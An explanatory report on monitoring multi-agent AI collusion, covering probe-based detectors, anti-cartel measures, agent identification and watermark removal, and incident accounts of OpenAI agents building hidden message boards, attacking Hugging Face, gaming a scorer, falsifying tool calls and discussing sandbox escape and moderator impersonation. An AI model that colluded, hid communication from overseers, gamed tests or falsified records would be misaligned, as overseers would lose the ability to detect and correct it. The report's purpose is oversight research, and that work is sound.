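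They then tested the probes, without further training, on seven different kinds of work. Six resemble ordinary office tasks, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. The seventh is a blackjack game in which one player counts the cards and passes the count to a partner through casual table talk, using a code the two invented for that game.

The partners' bets show why honest runs are useful for comparison. The correlation between their bets and the card count averaged 0.42, while the other players' correlations were near zero in both collusive and honest games. But the correlation for individual pairs ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, partly because some pairs carried out their scheme badly, so the bets in a single game could easily mislead.

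In each run, all the agents use the same model, so their shared origin cannot explain any difference between collusive and honest runs.

The probe is a logistic regression trained to separate colluding from honest agents in the committee runs. It gives each agent a score:

s = z · d

Here z is a list of numbers describing the agent's internal state, and d is the direction that best separates the two kinds of agent. A higher score means that the agent's state looks more like a colluder's. Since the overseer doesn't know which agents might be colluding, the scores have to be combined into one number for the group. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of doing this:

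- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the split, range, variance and average of the scores into a small classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation gives a classifier the agents' full internal states, ordered from the highest score to the lowest.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' internal states are to each other.

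If four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0, the peak is 2.1 and the split is 1.9. If all four colluded and each scored 2, the peak would still be high, but the split would be 0 because it needs honest agents for comparison. The tests in Ticino probably needed them too.

### Why no test is best in every case

If an overseer knew exactly which agents might collude and how collusion would change their scores, a likelihood-ratio test would be the best possible test for any chosen false-positive rate. This is a classic result by Neyman and Pearson. When the colluders are unknown, the overseer has to consider every possible group. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. The overseer can use the group that fits the data best or average over all of them, and neither method is always better.

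Whether the highest score or the sum of all scores is better for detecting collusion depends on how many agents are involved and how strongly collusion affects each one. Suppose ten agents have independent scores that normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If collusion raises one score by 4, the highest score jumps from about 1.5 to about 4, which is easy to notice. The sum also rises by 4, but it normally varies by about 3.2, so the change is easy to miss. If collusion instead raises all ten scores by 1, the sum rises by 10, about three times its normal variation, while the highest score rises by only 1.

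The same applies over time, where the highest score so far works better for detecting a rare but strong signal and the total works better for a weak but constant one. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every possible group and signal strength, and they think there probably isn't one.

Their results fit this. The table gives the AUROC on the blackjack games, followed by the AUROC on the office tasks.

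| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.56 |
| Deception Split | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.65 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.62 |
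| Activation Alignment | 1.00 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.72 |

On blackjack, the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. But an overseer has to choose a method before knowing which will be best. Activation Alignment was the only good choice for gpt-oss-20b but the worst for DeepSeek. Deception Split did worse than guessing on gpt-oss-20b. No method did as well on the office tasks.

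### Comparison with reading the transcript

Rose and colleagues also had language models read the table talk and look for anything suspicious. Qwen3-32B flagged 1 of the 20 collusive games and none of the 20 honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, flagged all 40, so neither model was useful for telling collusive games from honest ones.

Claude, the stronger model, did better with more information. When the researchers told it about the card-counting threat, it caught 19 of the 20 collusive games but also flagged 9 honest ones. With examples of similar games, it made no errors. With examples only from the committee runs, which the probes were trained on, it caught 11 and raised no false alarms. So the words did contain enough evidence, at least for a capable reader who knew what to look for. The probes' advantage is that they did well on a form of collusion that was not in their training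 data.

The AUROC figures also don't show how well the methods work when false alarms must be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method for Llama found every collusive blackjack game but only 38% of the collusive runs in the office tasks. The blackjack result was also measured against only 20 honest games. A method that raises no false alarms in 20 games could still flag up to about 14% of honest games in the long run, far too many for a system that runs thousands of agents.

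The number of agents also affects detection. With eight Qwen agents instead of four, the probes remained nearly perfect on blackjack, but on the office tasks the best method had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.74, depending on how many agents colluded.

### Collusion without instructions

All the colluders in NARCBench were told to collude, so the probes may have learned to recognise secret instructions instead of coordination. To guard against this, the researchers varied the wording of the scenarios and gave all agents in a committee the same final request before measuring their internal states. A probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents failed, as it should. But the colluders still had different standing instructions from the honest agents, and a single agent with a secret plan and no accomplice might well get a high score too.

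Collusion that nobody requested is a better test. Rose and colleagues used a setting designed by Shi and others, in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the system prevents the agents from sending each other enough text to check the work properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway. Of 480 rounds, 229 counted as collusive because at least one agent did this. The agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of those 229 rounds.

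The probes transferred only partly to this setting. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than guessing. The researchers also tried a setting modelled on the incident at OpenAI in which agents left messages for each other. Only four agents in 1,152 runs shared a solution, too few to support any conclusion.

The agents almost never mentioned colluding in the 229 rounds. This may mean that agents can collude without mentioning it, or that many of these rounds were not collusion. An agent that can't check work may accept it out of poor judgement, and Rose and colleagues say that they can't yet distinguish this from collusion. To help tell them apart, the overseer could ask fresh, isolated copies to judge the same incomplete work when its author can't return the favour. If these copies accept it as often as the original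 agents did, reciprocity is not the reason.

### The cost of relying on probes

Probing requires access to the internal states of every agent. A company that runs all its agents on open models has this access, and so does a developer that monitors its own models. But when a hotel's agent negotiates with a travel agency's, there may be no one who can read the internal states of both.

A threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. Suppose honest agents score about 0 and colluders about 2, and the overseer flags any score above 1. If a new kind of task raises every score by 1.5, colluders still score higher than honest agents, so the AUROC is unchanged, but the test now flags nearly everyone. The overseer therefore has to run honest agents on each new kind of task and set a new threshold. Rose and colleagues cite a study by Das and others in which telling agents about monitoring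 barely affected how well the probes ranked them but could sharply reduce how many colluders a fixed threshold caught.

The most serious harm may be false accusations against agents that are cooperating as they should. Two agents handling a confidential merger have private instructions, talk in a private channel and keep things from their colleagues, all on behalf of the people they work for. The honest committees in NARCBench had no private channel and no secrets, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often a probe would flag such a pair. Comparing many agents would add the false links between accounts described earlier. A high score is a good reason to examine records and rerun the task with isolated copies, but not to shut an agent down.

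### Measures from human institutions

Since detection is so uncertain, it also makes sense to make collusion harder or less rewarding. Idowu and colleagues collected methods used against cartels and corrupt officials and suggested equivalents for AI agents. How well these equivalents would work on copies of a model depends on what each original method assumes about the people it targets.

Sanctions are the most familiar response to collusion. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. An overseer could punish an AI agent by lowering its reward during training, taking away some of its tools, or excluding it from valuable work. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and others in which pricing programs learned to collude, and a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated the collusion. The penalty worked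 because the programs were still learning. Excluding one copy of a model that has finished training does not discourage the next copy, which has no memory of the punishment. Harsh penalties could also teach agents to avoid useful cooperation.

Leniency gives members of a cartel a reason to betray it. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the truck makers' cartel. Overseers of AI agents could similarly spare the first agent that reports an arrangement, or use a separate agent as a whistleblower. But leniency depends on each member having its own interests and fearing that another will confess first. Copies of a model tend to reason in the same way, so they may all confess or all stay silent. It is also unclear what immunity would be worth to an instance that ends when its task does. If the model is inclined to be honest, asking each copy separately may work as well as offering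 leniency.

Changing the rules of interaction looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on what agents want or fear. Auctioneers use sealed bids so that members of a bidding ring can't watch each other and punish anyone who breaks their agreement. Similarly, reviewers could submit their verdicts before they see anyone else's. These verdicts would also give an overseer some of the isolated decisions needed as a baseline. The overseer could also close the channel between two agents on a random sample of tasks. If the agents agree much more often when the channel is open, contact is causing the extra agreement, though the overseer would still have to find out whether that contact was legitimate.

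Agencies also rotate staff so that inspectors don't become too close to the firms they inspect. Rotation is easy with AI agents, because an overseer can replace a reviewer with a fresh copy that has the same skills but no history with the agent it reviews. This would end any arrangement that exists only in the old copy's context. The fresh copy would still share any bias in the weights, so avoiding that bias requires a different model, and even that may help less than expected. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of probe, the pairs from different families did slightly worse.

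## Records, marks and behaviour that identify agents without relying on style

An overseer needs to know which agent is which to replace a reviewer with a fresh copy or rerun a task with isolated copies. It can't tell copies of a model apart by style, because they share writing habits, but it can use records, which stay the same when an agent changes its voice. Different parties hold different records, and two large incidents in 2026 showed that identifying agents depends heavily on who holds them.

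### Logs and signatures

The most direct evidence is the log kept by the company that runs the model. If two copies wrote in different styles, such as a pirate's and a librarian's, the log would still show them as two sessions of one model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends which records developers and deployers (businesses that put a model to use) should keep and give to investigators on request. It emphasises records of tool use and the model's written reasoning, which can help explain why an agent acted as it did.

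Outsiders can't see these logs unless the company shares them. If someone runs an open model on their own machines, the only log is theirs, and they can delete it.

A digital signature lets outsiders check part of an agent's identity. The operator keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If even one word has been changed, the check fails. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published HTTP Message Signatures, a voluntary common format for signing web requests.

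A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the message. An operator can give one key to a thousand copies or a separate key to each, and the signature doesn't show which model is using the key. Anyone who steals the key can sign too. An agent that is breaking its instructions has little reason to sign, so a missing signature is suspicious only where nearly everyone signs.

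### Accounts, timing and network addresses

Websites also record when an account opened, who registered it, and what it posted and when. But an account name can prove little about who is posting, as events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed in early 2026. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts managed the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that an attacker could post as any agent (Euronews, 2026). Euronews also described a person who had posed as a language model and written one of the site's most viral posts.

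Unlike writing style, the registration records show which 88 agents have the same owner. But that owner could be running them on several models, and another owner could be running the same models.

Timing can help separate agents that act on their own from agents that people steer. Many Moltbook agents used OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals. Li (2026) measured how regularly each agent posted, using the coefficient of variation:

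CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts after gaps of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.04. One that posts after gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 11.5 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.3, which looks more like a person posting in a short session and then leaving. Li applied this measure to about 227,000 posts and 447,000 comments over 14 days. Li classed the 15.3% of active agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as influenced by people. Li concluded that people were behind most of the viral stories about agents founding religions and turning against humanity.

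The other 30% or so fell in between. The method also depends on the waking schedule. An autonomous agent that replies whenever a customer writes would have irregular gaps, while a person could schedule posts to appear every four hours. Regular timing is also weak evidence of coordination, because two strangers' agents may wake at the same time if they use the same program with the same settings.

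Network addresses are numbers that show where a connection came from. A website can record them, but usually only the company that owns an address can identify the customer who was using it. Many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the address often identifies only the cloud provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the agent connects through a relay such as Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, the website can record only the relay's address.

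### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the model's operator deliberately adds to text, unlike a fingerprint, which nobody planned. One common kind works as follows:

1. Before the model writes each token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. The program makes green tokens somewhat more likely, and then picks the next token as usual. The split changes with the preceding token, so readers see no favourite words.
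3. A detector with the same key reconstructs the split for every token and counts how many are green.

Ordinary text should be about half green. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates:

z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The z-score is the excess of green tokens divided by its standard deviation. If a text of 200 tokens has 140 green ones, z is 5.7, and unmarked text has less than a one in 100 million chance of scoring that high.

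Rewriting removes the mark wherever it changes a token or the token before it. Suppose half of the 200 positions keep their mark and the other half go back to an even split. The text then has about 120 green tokens, z falls to 2.8, and about one unmarked text in 350 would score as high. An overseer checking many messages could not rely on that score. But z returns to 5.7 with 800 tokens of equally altered text.

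Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported in 2023 that after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, their detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That result is old, and a modern model told to rewrite everything may leave fewer of the original word pairs for the detector to use. An overseer could easily collect 800 tokens from one agent, but would need to know that the same agent wrote all of them.

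Agents' working messages are also hard to mark. When a model copies an invoice number, the next token is nearly certain, so making green tokens more likely changes almost nothing. A model that explains or argues has far more freedom in its choice of words, so its text can hold a much stronger mark. Fingerprints have the same weakness, as Modarres and colleagues found with rewrites of supplied passages.

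A watermark identifies the key used to generate a text, not the model. All copies of a model normally write with the same key, so texts by copy A and copy B have the same expected share of green tokens, and counting those tokens cannot show which copy wrote a text. An operator could give every copy its own key, but the detector would then have to try them all. With 1,000 keys and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for each, about 1% of unmarked texts would match some key by chance. That error rate is manageable, but only the operator who assigned the keys could run the test.

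The mark can also point to the wrong author. If agent B quotes three paragraphs by agent A, B's message carries the mark of A's model. If every message on a system passes through one editing model, the editor's mark may replace the original. The program that picks the tokens adds the mark, so anyone who runs an open model can leave it out.

The marks required by current laws on AI text would not reveal which copy of a model wrote it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificially generated, in a machine-readable form. It exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also call for the provider's name or code in a file's metadata, but that metadata is lost when someone copies the text into a message.

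### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to part of its systems. According to Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic software, Hugging Face did not know which model was driving the agent or who was operating it. The law firm Steptoe reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions from its logs. Those logs showed what the agent had done, but the information about who had sent it was in another company's files.

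That company, OpenAI, says in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, decided the next day that this was probably connected to the intrusion, and told the public on 21 July. The main attack had ended eight days earlier.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer.

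OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, so they did not have to identify the agents from style. According to the transcripts, about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. To check that the set was reasonably complete, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity.

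Stylometry would have been hard to apply to the board. Agents wrote words in capitals joined by underscores, and put sender, recipient and request into one long string. Nearly all the messages began with "zz", which made them easy to find among some 20 million entries but would not have helped anyone tell the writers apart.

The agents also needed to tell each other apart, so they chose names, often based on their tasks. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. When a second agent with the same task arrived, it picked a different ending for its name to avoid confusion with the first. But the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in a group project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

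The transcripts also contain better evidence of coordination than shared mistakes or similar answers would be. The second PHASEONE agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. An isolated copy would have no reason to do that, so the similarity between copies is a poor explanation for it.

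About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, which limits how far the transcripts can be trusted. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They saw no sign of larger ones, but a better falsification would be harder to spot. The falsifications were aimed at the scorer and apparently not at people. The agents also left their written reasoning unaltered, which is one reason the investigators could follow what happened, but investigators can't assume the same of logs in general.

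The records also had ordinary gaps. Some agents used other channels, including an earlier board. Many transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, so the set covered slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably did not alter the messages but cannot rule it out.

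Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. In one case, the Sol analyst failed to make clear that an agent in the incident had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no clear case of Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have caught one. An overseer with complete logs may therefore still depend on a copy of a suspect model to read them, and using a second model would be a sensible precaution.

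### The wiki board

After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen looked for other traces of AI agents on the internet. They had no access to OpenAI's records. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked another model, Kimi K3, to suggest the kinds of website where agents might be leaving text, then searched those sites. On 4 September they published "Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board".

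The board was DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 agent posts there and about 1,000 more on other sites, under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI had apparently given the agents timed research questions and let them read the web but not post. The agents used the wiki to pass each other answers and sources. Posting began on 24 May, and about 13,000 of the edits came in the week from 16 June. When a moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

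Several things connected the posts to OpenAI, and the most obvious was the names the agents used. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names alone are weak evidence, because anyone can type a name into a wiki, and someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have chosen the same ones.

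About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The edits' addresses are closer to one clue than to thousands, because agents running in the same place all have the same kind of address. If OpenAI's agents always used Azure and a fifth of all other agents did, Azure addresses would be only five times as likely from OpenAI's agents as from others.

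The timing of visits was stronger evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Visits from OpenAI's office network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, and the browsing looked like a person's. The agents had been making thousands of edits a week, but they stopped the next day, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. That timing was unlikely to be a coincidence, although the visits alone could have come from an employee curious about somebody else's board. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

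An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki agents were unrelated to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the public evidence fits that. The wiki agents were answering questions about subjects such as American construction wages, while the others were trying to break into software. Nearly all the wiki posts also came before the Hugging Face board opened on 8 July. This evidence distinguishes the two jobs but doesn't show whether the same model was doing both. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's disclosures for that.

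The wiki agents discussed concealment. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), some posts shared possible ways to impersonate the wiki's moderators, but the article does not report that any agent passed as one. The researchers had the posts but not the agents' reasoning, so they could often only guess at what the agents did next. Impersonating a moderator would depend mainly on accounts and permissions, so checking signatures would stop it more reliably than comparing writing styles.

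None of these accounts describes an agent changing its style to keep readers from recognising its model. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that the agents on the wiki "were not hiding their affiliation". They wanted other agents to find and understand their posts, and disguise would have made that harder.

### What the searches could find

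Within days, other people had found more boards. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Many had searched for exact strings of data from the German wiki, similar usernames, or posts about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. The sites they found included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008.

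These clues vary in strength. A long string of random-looking data is unlikely to appear on two sites by chance, so a match suggests that the same group of agents, or at least the same information, reached both. A shared question is weaker evidence, since two groups of agents could take the same test without any contact.

Wording did help with the search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had an AI agent look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of these finds are small, and the volunteers have been unable to link most of the sites to any company. Researchers can use repeated phrases to find more boards, but identifying who runs the agents requires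 an address, a log or an admission.

The existence of a message board doesn't show whose agents created it either. Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, also turned a public site into a message board. An investigator who attributed every new board to OpenAI's agents would sometimes accuse the wrong developer.

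A company may have the right records and not disclose what they show. Outsiders learned about the wiki only because four people happened to look. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks before the report came out. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained that it had historically treated such behaviour as a research question, to be described in research publications, and not as a security incident. OpenAI has since published a framework for disclosing such cases, as Santos Paulo (2026) notes in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*.

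The searchers found agents that wrote in public, reused strings and in many cases mentioned their developer. Agents that coordinated without doing any of this would not be in the sample, so these cases can't show how common such agents are or whether coordinating agents usually leave their names.

Comparing independent searches can sometimes show roughly how much they all missed. By 9 September, Von Arx's group had counted 23 previously unreported sites and Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, had counted 18. Suppose 12 sites were on both lists. Yoon would then have found about half of the group's 23, which would suggest that his 18 were about half of the total, or around 35 sites. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other, and many of the searchers were following the same strings and usernames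 from the same wiki. Both searches would probably miss a board where agents had used new names and unrelated wording, and the estimate would leave it out too.
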